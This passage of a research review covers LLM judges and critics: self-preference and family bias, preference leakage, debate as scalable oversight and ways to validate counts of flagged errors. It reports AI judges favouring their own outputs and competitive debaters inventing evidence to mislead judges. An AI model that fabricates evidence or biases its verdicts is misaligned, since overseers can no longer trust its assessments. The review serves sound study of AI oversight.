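Seven of the 20 models fell short of 80% accuracy even when one answer was clearly better, so their results mean little. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. Neither the quality of a model's own answers nor its accuracy as a judge predicted its bias. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model had bias scores of 2.4 and 22.6 points, so a finding about one version of a judge may not apply to the next.

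This seems to conflict with the finding by Chen, Wang and colleagues that larger models are less biased. But the largest biases they found were in very small models, which may simply have been poor judges. Once a model can judge competently, greater ability may not make it less biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that, at least on mathematics and MMLU, stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. A stronger critic from the debater's family would therefore probably make fewer errors, but might be no more likely to recognise the ones it made.

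In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that recent models still preferred their own output to better human work.

Asking judges more specific questions may reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four of the most biased models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then decided the winner by majority vote across the five qualities. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%, but a majority vote can still favour the less accurate answer.

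### Relatives by training

Suppose a start-up trains a Mistral model on answers written by GPT. The new model's answers will probably resemble GPT's in wording and structure, and may repeat some of its mistakes. If a GPT judge then rates them, it isn't an independent check, even though the two models come from different families. Dawei Li and colleagues call this problem *preference leakage*, and found that judges favoured models trained on data generated by the judge itself or a closely related model.

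A training experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues fits this account. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same ChatGPT-generated conversations. Afterwards, each model overrated itself by only 1 to 2 points when judging the pair's answers. The developers' own finished versions of the two models, which had different training data, overrated themselves by 6.1 and 7.6 points. Shared training data seems to have led each model to judge the other family's answers more as it judged its own.

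Preference leakage also makes same-family preference harder to detect. If a GPT judge favours both GPT models and other companies' models trained on GPT output, the gap between how it treats GPT models and how it treats other companies' models will shrink. A study may then report little family bias even though the judge is far from neutral. Developers rarely publish full details of their training data, so users often cannot rule this out.

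Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each text is to the judge. An unusually predictable text from another family would be a warning sign. But a text can also be predictable for harmless reasons, such as containing a standard phrase or a well-known fact. Companies that sell access to closed models also often do not reveal the probabilities needed to measure predictability.

### How far the bias extends to factual errors

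The lifts of 3.4 to 8.4 points that Awuni and colleagues found are a poor estimate of favouritism in fact-checking. Their judges compared whole answers to open-ended prompts, where familiar wording and structure can influence the verdict. Checking one claim at a time exposes a critic to less of the writer's style. The effect appears to be smaller when the critic also has a reliable source or reference answer. *MemLens* found a difference of about 0.3 points, and *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* found one in the opposite direction. Each compared only one pair of judges, so other models could still show larger effects.

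A critic working from memory is more of a concern. The MMLU results suggest that when a model judges its own answers, favouritism can add to the problem of shared false beliefs. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that judges give higher scores to models from their own family, but their main estimate combines accuracy with five other qualities. It is still unknown how much extra credit a critic gives a false claim from a model in its own family, beyond what their shared beliefs explain.

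It is also unclear whether judges underrate other families' answers or only overrate their own family's. Awuni and colleagues' method cannot separate these effects because it compares two answers at a time, so every win for one is a loss for the other. The equation Spiliopoulou and colleagues used has a similar limitation. Its leniency term sets each judge's normal level by how it rates other families, so a judge that marks other families down looks the same as a strict judge that raises its own family's scores.

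*MemLens* gives the clearest evidence against judges being harsher on other families. Its Qwen judge was more lenient than its GPT judge towards other families' answers as well as Qwen's. But a critic can raise more false alarms against other families without favouring its own. For example, Song's reviewers said that some real tools did not exist, and a critic from the writer's own family would be more likely to recognise those tools.

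To test whether a critic is harsher on another family or more lenient on its own, researchers could compare it with a critic from a third family, using the same true claims from the first two. Suppose a Claude critic wrongly flags 5% of Claude's true claims and 10% of GPT's. If a Gemini critic flags 5% of each, the Claude critic is harsher on GPT. If the Gemini critic flags 10% of each, the Claude critic is more lenient on Claude.

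## Whether debate makes the judge's verdict on facts more accurate

Most of the judges described so far read only an answer, but a judge in a debate also reads an argument against it, which ought to make the verdict more accurate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker models answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little benefit over letting the judge answer alone.

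### A critic for code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues studied the less promising case, in which the judge can see the whole problem. In each pairing, one strong model is both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family is the judge. The June 2026 rewrite of their paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics to the original programming problems and logic puzzles.

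The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when the judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's arguments for it (consultancy), the solution with the critic's opening speech, or a full debate with rebuttals.

| Subject | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
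| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
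| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate reliably beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairs, the larger Qwen pair on mathematics and code, and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on mathematics. The judges missed fewer errors after a debate and rejected about as many right solutions as before.

Some of this advantage comes from consultancy making the judge less accurate. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher after a debate than after consultancy, but no higher than when it saw the solution alone. During consultancy, the proposer's explanations had led the judge to accept wrong solutions. Full debate improved the score by more than one point over the solution alone in only four rows.

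A reader of the post objected that debate might score higher on macro-F1 because the metric penalises lopsided verdicts, even from a judge that is only guessing. Consultancy makes verdicts more lopsided because judges agree more often. If half the solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. The researchers replied that this effect could account for only about 1 point of the larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain on code. Plain accuracy also rose by about 11 points for both logic pairs. For the larger Qwen pair, it rose by 7.6 points on code but only 2.5 points on mathematics.

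The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain on code fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better after consultancy.

In the logic and code pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94–99% of solutions. A good opening critique already contains a test case on which the program fails, or a grid that breaks the proposed rule, and further argument rarely changes how the judge assesses it. For a single verdict, asking for one critique without a debate therefore takes less compute and is about as accurate.

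### What the judge does with the critique

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate makes the judge more accurate only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of repeating them.

These judges showed little sign of being able to tell when a critic was right, an ability that could let them benefit even from a critic no better than themselves. In the logic and code pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critique was within 3 points of the critic's own. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge could gain much by adopting its critic's verdicts.

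Debate can fail even when the critic is better at checking solutions than at writing them. The strong models solved 60–74% of the problems and correctly classified 76–91% of the solutions, and they showed this gap even in the pairings where debate failed. A critic that checks well can still have nothing to add if the judge checks equally well.

To see whether judges checked the critic's objections, the researchers reviewed transcripts and measured how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking. In the pairings that gained accuracy, the rate was 78–100%. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the smaller Qwen judge's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. With a critic, these two judges mostly summarised what the critic had said.

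Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiments cannot show how much each matters. The reported rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they do not measure how much a judge checked before following a mistaken critic.

The rewritten post provides some evidence that judges follow mistaken critics. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The post does not specify whether this is recall on right solutions, wrong solutions or both. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564, and the smaller Qwen judge's from 0.775 to 0.522. The researchers conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to work the problem out themselves.

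But the researchers caution that critics, especially the better ones, tend to be wrong on harder questions, so the three judges' figures are not comparable. The same problem affects each judge's drop, since the judge might have failed on many of those questions without a critic. Comparing a judge's verdicts on the same questions with and without the critique would show how much harm the critic did.

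All the critics and judges were from the same family, so they may also have shared mistakes. Another reader pointed out that a judge might understand arguments from its own family better but miss the same errors. The researchers promised to run cross-family debates within days and said they expected the shared errors to matter more than the better understanding. The post still contains no such results, and none appear to have been published elsewhere.

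### Competitive and collaborative debate

Elasky's critic could agree with the proposer. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested debaters who had to take opposite sides. They used RealMistake, a benchmark in which people have marked whether each response by an older model contains an error. In one of its three tasks, fact verification, GPT-4 had decided whether a piece of evidence supported the claims in a sentence, and the debaters argued over whether GPT-4's response was wrong.

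In competitive debate, each debater tries to convince the judge of its assigned answer. In collaborative debate, the debaters still defend different answers, but are instructed to quote the source, concede good points, add evidence the other has missed and name a weakness in their own case. A program marks which quotations match the source. The two models debate only if they disagree at the start, so the procedure cannot correct a mistake they share.

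Chen, Niu and colleagues report F1 and F2, a similar score that gives recall more weight. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

The F1 and F2 scores determine recall (*R*) and precision, since 3/*R* = 5/F2 − 2/F1. The table gives the recall and precision figures for fact verification. GPT-4o-mini judged all four debates.

| Method | Recall | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|
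| GPT-4o-mini alone | 88% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 92% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, competitive | 62% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaborative | 94% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, competitive | 19% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, collaborative | 89% | 67% |

Competitive debate made GPT-4o-mini much worse at catching wrong responses. It caught 88% of them by itself, but only 19% after judging a debate between itself and DeepSeek-R1. The debaters often invented evidence and made overconfident claims.

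The benefit of collaboration is much less clear. About 63% of the responses contained an error, so a judge that flagged every response would have a precision of 63%, a recall of 100% and an F2 of about 0.89, which is higher than any method in the table. Collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama came close to flagging every response, and its F1 was slightly lower than either model's alone. It caught more errors mainly because it flagged more responses.

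The paper also gives a theoretical argument against competition. If each debater cares only about winning, its speech may reveal nothing about which answer is true. A rational judge can ignore the debate, so it need not do worse than before, but in the worst case it does no better. The paper proves that collaboration is at least as good by comparing this worst case with the best case for collaboration, so part of the ranking follows from the definitions. The proof also assumes that collaborative debaters try to inform the judge, which a prompt cannot guarantee.

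To estimate how much a second model could add, Chen, Niu and colleagues imagined a perfect judge that chose the right answer whenever either model gave it. For pairs drawn from six models, this judge would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's mistakes, with larger reductions for models from different companies. These figures make debate look more promising than it is, because a real judge does not know which model to believe. There are only two possible verdicts, so even if a coin toss replaced the second model, the perfect judge would remove about half of the better model's mistakes.

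Using two different models seemed to help. On fact verification, one GPT-4o-mini working alone had an F2 of 0.828. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini debating collaboratively had 0.789, and GPT-4o-mini debating collaboratively with Llama had 0.855. But Llama was also slightly better than GPT-4o-mini at the task, and no test paired two different models from one family.

In these mixed debates, the judge was always the same model as one of the debaters, which could allow the favouritism found in other judging tasks. When Llama replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge of the two models' competitive debates, the average F2 across the three tasks rose from 0.564 to 0.802. The same change made almost no difference to collaborative debates. Either judge could have favoured its own arguments, but Llama may simply have been harder to mislead. Distinguishing these explanations would require a judge unrelated to both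 debaters.

### Biases that grow during discussion

Discussion can make a judge's verdict depend more on things that should not matter. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers, read a critic's response and then reconsider over three rounds. They repeated each comparison after swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one of them, adding a remark that most people preferred one, or telling the judge to reason before deciding. They counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

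Verdicts became less consistent after the first exchange with the critic, and later rounds did not restore consistency. For example, when the answers switched places, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in 79% of cases when judging alone, but in only 67% after one round with another copy of itself as critic.

With a critic from another family, the judge's consistency sometimes fell less and sometimes more than with a copy of itself. On one of the two datasets, averaged over the four changes, GPT-4o-mini's consistency as judge fell by 9.7 points with a copy of itself as critic and by 3.8 points with Llama. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further lost 6.8 points with its own copy, 12.2 with GPT-4o-mini and 3.6 with Llama. Llama lost between 6 and 7 points with either a copy of itself or GPT-4o-mini as critic.

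The measure counts every changed verdict, so some of the drop may come from randomness that the discussion added, not from a stronger bias. The critic's instructions also encouraged it to disagree with the judge, which could lead the judge to abandon a correct verdict. And the judges were choosing the better of two answers, which involves much more than checking facts.

Letting a judge read several independent verdicts avoided most of the problem, and consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's. Using a critic modified to ignore the answers' order also helped. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers switched places rose over the three rounds and ended slightly above its level without debate.

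Discussion among critics doesn't necessarily produce a better critique either. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (2026), researchers who had written 44 economics meta-analyses ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. They preferred a report that one model had written in a single pass to the reports from two debate tools, one of which used about thirty times as many tokens. The rankings measure usefulness, so the debate tools' reports could still have contained fewer factual mistakes.

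### People and models judging factual claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim, one for and one against, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time.

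Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views benefited most, finishing at 71.1% after debate and 56.0% after consultancy. Sceptical judges scored 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Debate helped partly by protecting judges from persuasive wrong arguments. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% kept it. However, a model that chose its own answer would probably be wrong less often than this consultant, so the comparison may exaggerate how much debate improves on ordinary AI advice.

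The study also used AI judges. With their default settings, they were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. When a prompt gave them the background and beliefs of a particular kind of person, they were right 78.5% of the time. These figures are for accuracy after the debate, so they don't show how much the debate contributed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, directly measured how debate changed the verdicts of judges from several families. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, and each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The debaters had no sources hidden from the judge.

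| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debate could help them only a little. Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, did no better than guessing after the debate.

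Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge from the debaters' family, and its accuracy fell more than that of any other commercial model. This could mean that judges are more easily misled by models from their own family, but the evidence is weak because the decline could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell by 7.8 points after consultancy, so it may be easily swayed by any argument. Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that it was too close in ability to the debaters to benefit from their arguments. Favouritism towards one side is an unlikely cause, since both debaters were the same model. Repeating the debates with GPT debaters would help settle the question. If sharing a family with the debaters is the problem, Claude's accuracy should fall less and the GPT judges should do worse.

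People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, which is only modestly better than guessing. After consultancy, it was about 50%. Their starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants held a false belief about the subject. The researchers wrote the statements and no subject experts checked them, so some of the labels may be wrong.

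The experiment also tested panels of AI judges that discussed the debate afterwards. Some judges were told to hold a true general belief about the subject, and others a false one. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

Outnumbered judges were less likely to give up a right answer in the mixed panels. Among the seven copies of Claude, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that mixing families helps during a discussion, but the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, which may have contributed to the result.

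### From code and logic to facts

The critic probably needs to be better than the judge on factual questions too. More reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, so the critic would need better recall of facts than the judge, or access to a source. A critic from another model family could have one of these advantages, but a weaker critic might only mislead the judge.

Critiques of factual claims are likely to be harder to check than critiques of code. A judge can work through the input on which a program supposedly fails, but without a source it may accept a corrected date simply because the critic sounds confident. Judges could therefore depend even more on the critic in debates about facts than in debates about code, but no one has measured how accurately they judge the same factual claims when the critique is right and when it is wrong.

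It is also unclear whether rebuttals are as useless in disputes about facts. In Ji's experiment with three copies of one model, the second round mostly repeated the first, but all three copies had the same evidence. A debater that can search between rounds might find a document that settles the dispute.

Elasky, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues all scored the verdict on the question under debate, not every factual claim the debaters made. A judge that reached the right verdict while believing an invented statistic would therefore be scored as correct.

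## What a count of flagged errors measures and how to validate it

A debate judge gives one verdict, while a critic lists errors, and the number it lists is the critique count. This count depends on the errors in the text, as well as on how much the debater said, the critic's instructions, and which version of the critic read the text.

### What changes the count besides the errors

A longer text usually contains more true claims that a judge could wrongly flag as errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 published AI papers. The average NeurIPS paper had 3.8 flags in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Between those years, NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file, so the researchers repeated the count on the first ten pages of each paper. The average still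 rose, so longer files cannot be the whole explanation.

Texts of equal length can also contain different numbers of checkable claims, so a raw count of flagged errors favors vague debaters. A debater who says that American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022 could have the figure, the month or the year wrong, while one who says only that it "rose sharply" gives a critic little to check.

Duplicates raise the count too. A critic may flag a wrong figure where the debater introduces it and again where the debater draws a conclusion from it. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured repetition between reviewers of the same paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The average review contained 7.2 criticisms in the 2026 cycle and 7.3 in the 2027 cycle, so adding up three reviews' lists would have shown a slight increase. But the number of distinct problems that three reviews raised together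 fell from 19.9 to 19.0.

Some flags are correct but trivial, and a critic that lists more problems tends to include more of these. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They then rated critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and noted any invented bugs or nitpicks.

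CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, but it also reported far more nitpicks and nonexistent problems. Longer critiques were more likely both to catch the bug and to contain a spurious complaint. The researchers could adjust this trade-off with a setting that rewarded longer lists of problems. At the setting's four values, one version of the critic commented on an average of two, three, four and five passages in the same code.

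McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of cases, this reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic was evidently finding real faults, unless reviewers lowered their ratings simply because they had read a critique. But in about three-quarters of cases, the problem was minor or not real.

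Recent models draw many of their criticisms from supporting detail. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, had four GPT and Claude models review 800 conference papers with long appendices. On the ICLR papers, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2021 to 2024. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol drew on the appendix for roughly 60–70% of their criticisms, compared with less than 30% for the older GPT-5.

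These criticisms may well be correct, and only 14% of the weaknesses the models listed for the ICLR papers came from the appendix alone. But many of the criticisms concerned small statistical details that had little to do with the paper's main contribution. A debate critic that did the same might flag both a carelessly rounded percentage and an invented study, and each would count as one error.

A critic may also report faults because its instructions ask for them. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) gave ChatGPT a different featured article every day for a month and asked it to "find at least one error". This prompt implies that the article contains an error and does not ask for a complete list. ChatGPT usually offered one or two, 56 in all for 31 articles, so the total does not measure how many errors the articles contained.

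A small change in a prompt's wording can change how generously a model judges. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, told models reviewing conference submissions that most submissions are not accepted, and that they should neither inflate nor deflate their scores. For four of the models, removing that sentence raised the share of papers rated above the acceptance threshold by 8 to 21 percentage points. This effect is on ratings, but a more generous critic may also list fewer faults.

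Replacing the critic with a newer version can have a much larger effect. Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, while Opus 4.6, released that February, listed 12 for the same papers. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the weaknesses listed for 30 papers and found support in the text for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If GPT-6.1 Sol's judgments were correct, the newer version raised about twice as many well-founded criticisms with only slightly lower precision. Opus 5.5 may be the better critic, but its counts are not comparable with those from Opus 4.6. A debater checked by Opus 5.5 could appear twice as inaccurate as an equally careful one checked by Opus 4.6.

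### From flags to errors

Once someone has merged the duplicates, the expected count depends on four quantities. Let *N* be the number of checkable claims, *E* the number that are false, *R* the critic's recall and *A* its false-alarm rate. The critic flags a share *R* of the false claims and a share *A* of the true ones:

expected flags = *R* × *E* + *A* × (*N* − *E*)

For the 40-claim transcript in the earlier example, with 8 false claims, a recall of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.125, this gives:

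0.75 × 8 + 0.125 × 32 = 6 + 4 = 10

Someone who knows the two rates can work backwards from the flags to the errors. Collecting the terms in *E* gives flags = *A* × *N* + (*R* − *A*) × *E*, so:

estimated errors = (flags − *A* × *N*) / (*R* − *A*)

If every claim were true, the critic would raise *A* × *N* flags, which is 5 here. Each false claim adds *R* − *A* flags to that number on average, which is 0.625 here. Ten flags therefore imply (10 − 5) / 0.625 = 8 errors.

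*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction for the share of answers that a judge marks correct. The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The uncorrected count is right on average only when missed errors and false alarms cancel out, which for this critic requires a third of the claims to be false. The count is too high when fewer claims are false and too low when more are, so raw counts understate the differences between debaters. For example, a debater with 2 errors in 40 claims would receive 6.25 flags on average and one with 20 errors in 40 would receive 17.5, so a tenfold difference in errors would appear as a less than threefold difference in flags.

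The correction is unreliable for a single transcript because the number of flags varies by chance. If the critic happened to raise only 4 flags, the formula would give −1.6 errors. The correction works better on totals from many debates.

### When the critic treats two debaters differently

The correction also fails if it uses the wrong rates. Suppose two debaters each make 8 errors in 40 claims, but the critic catches fewer of Debater B's errors and raises fewer false alarms about its correct claims.

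| | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Critic's recall | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Critic's false-alarm rate | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Expected flags | 10 | 5.6 |
| Estimated errors, using the rates for Debater A | 8 | about 1 |
| Estimated errors, using each debater's own rates | 8 | 8 |

The raw count makes Debater A look almost twice as inaccurate as Debater B. Correcting both counts with Debater A's rates makes the comparison worse, because it subtracts five false alarms from Debater B's total when the critic raised fewer than two against Debater B. The comparison is right only when each count is corrected with that debater's own rates.

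The precision of the flags alone would not reveal the problem. About 71% of the flags against Debater B are correct, compared with 60% against Debater A, so the critic looks more reliable on Debater B even though it misses B's errors more often.

A critic's rates could differ this way because it favours its own family, because it gets the same facts wrong as one debater, or because one debater's mistakes are harder to spot. Whatever the cause, researchers have to measure the rates separately for each debater's family, and preferably for each model.

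Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example of this failure. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

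The cause was the formula's denominator, *R* − *A*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often. Mistral's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The Gemma 4 judge was also much worse at judging Gemma 3 and also put it behind, whereas a judge favouring its own family would have made the opposite mistake.

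Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when new material contains more or fewer errors than the material used to measure the judge, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's biology results show that the rates can also depend on which model wrote the answer.

Using separate rates removed most of the bias in biology but left the estimates too uncertain to be useful. For Mistral, the 95% interval for Gemma 3's lead ran from −63.5 to 52.8 points, because dividing by a *J* close to zero magnifies any sampling error. An alternative, PPI++, starts with the accuracy in a human-labelled sample. It then adjusts this figure by comparing the judge's verdicts on the sample with its verdicts on everything else, giving those verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

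When two models are nearly tied, correcting with shared rates can show a clear lead for one of them, even if the judge seems to treat both alike. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the differences in the judges' *J* could have been due to chance. The correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points under one judge and 5.7 under the other, with intervals that excluded a tie.

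### What people found when they checked the flags

Bianchi and colleagues did one of the larger human checks of errors flagged by a model. They reviewed all 316 flags that their GPT-5 system had raised in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Before this review, a second GPT-5 pass had removed the flags it classified as mistaken.

To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. When people have checked flags from the same kind of text, there is a simpler way to estimate the total, which does not need the number of claims or the false-alarm rate:

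estimated errors = flags × precision / recall

For the invented transcript, this gives 10 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 8, as before. For the published papers, which averaged 4.66 flags each, it gives about 6.5 errors per paper. This supports the researchers' view that their count is probably an underestimate. But the 6.5 is rough, because they measured precision on papers that each had at least one flag the system rated serious, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

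Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 serious enough to affect the results or confuse a typical reader, so about one in four flags identified a serious mistake.

Bayer, an experienced Wikipedia editor, checked all 56 errors that ChatGPT alleged in the featured articles and confirmed 38 (68%). The confirmed errors included a distance of 5 miles converted to 10 kilometres and a skyscraper listed with 70 floors instead of 67. The mistaken flags included one for a cost figure's missing inflation adjustment, which displayed correctly on Bayer's screen, and one in which ChatGPT measured the distance from an archaeological site to the coast using the wrong point on the shore.

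Bayer could not settle every flag. ChatGPT objected to a Wikipedia statement that *People* magazine had ranked the actor Chris Pratt second on a list. Bayer thought ChatGPT was probably right that no such ranking existed, but the news article Wikipedia cited supported the statement. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the statement is checked against the truth or against the cited source. Anyone using a debate critic would need to make the same choice in advance.

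These precision figures are close to those from two studies described earlier, one of AI reviewers' criticisms of *Nature*-family papers and one of a fact-checker's verdicts on computer networking. Across the four studies, about a seventh to a third of the flags were wrong. None of the texts was a debate, and precision would probably be lower when the debater being judged makes few errors.

### Validating a count

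Validation starts with deciding what counts as one error. Gusev counts each problem that needs one fix as a unit, with a quotation showing where the critic raised it. In a debate, a wrong date would then be one error however many conclusions the debater draws from it, and a sentence with a wrong date and a wrong name would contain two. Researchers also need to decide beforehand whether omissions, exaggerations and disputed claims count.

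The next step is to merge flags that describe the same problem. Gusev used GPT-6 Luna for this and compared its groupings with the majority result from three other models. The majority also joined 83.6% of the pairs of flags that Luna joined, and Luna joined 78.4% of the pairs that the majority joined. No person checked the merging, so all four models could have made the same mistakes without anyone noticing. Someone validating a debate critic should check a sample of the merged flags by hand, because every missed duplicate adds to the count.

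People should check a random sample of the flags against sources, without seeing which model wrote the text or raised the flag. The sample should include enough flags against each debater to estimate precision for each one. Checkers should not rate their own work, since McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically gave their own critiques inflated ratings.

*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) avoids the cost of experts by having models from different companies vote on whether each alleged problem is real. The paper describes the result as a rough estimate without a gold standard. If the voting models make the same mistakes as the critic, they will confirm some of its false alarms.

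Checking a critic's flags cannot reveal the errors it missed, so measuring recall requires texts with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of such texts, whose subjects include medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and described the errors in the others.

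Recchia and colleagues scored models on recognising that something was wrong and on naming the actual error. In one test, models read arguments about whether a program worked. The best F1 score for recognising whether an argument reached the right conclusion was 0.97, but the best model correctly explained only 77% of the mistaken arguments. When an argument reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, the best model found the fault 40% of the time and human experts scored only 26%, so the task may be partly ambiguous. A critic should therefore get credit for a known error only if it names that error. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether explanations matched, and this could have favoured some styles of explanation.

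Researchers can also plant errors in the debaters' own text, as Litvak did in psychology papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples, such as changing a 2.25-fold increase in speed to 2.5-fold in the abstract but not the results, or strengthening "performs comparably" to "consistently surpasses". A critic can catch these by comparing one part of the paper with another. A debate transcript may contain nothing that contradicts an invented statistic, so a test for debate critics also needs errors that take outside knowledge to detect.

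Planted errors can also make recall figures misleading in other ways. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that a critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs unusually hard to find. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average than naturally occurring ones. Planting the same kinds of errors in each debater's text at least makes the comparison between debaters fairer.

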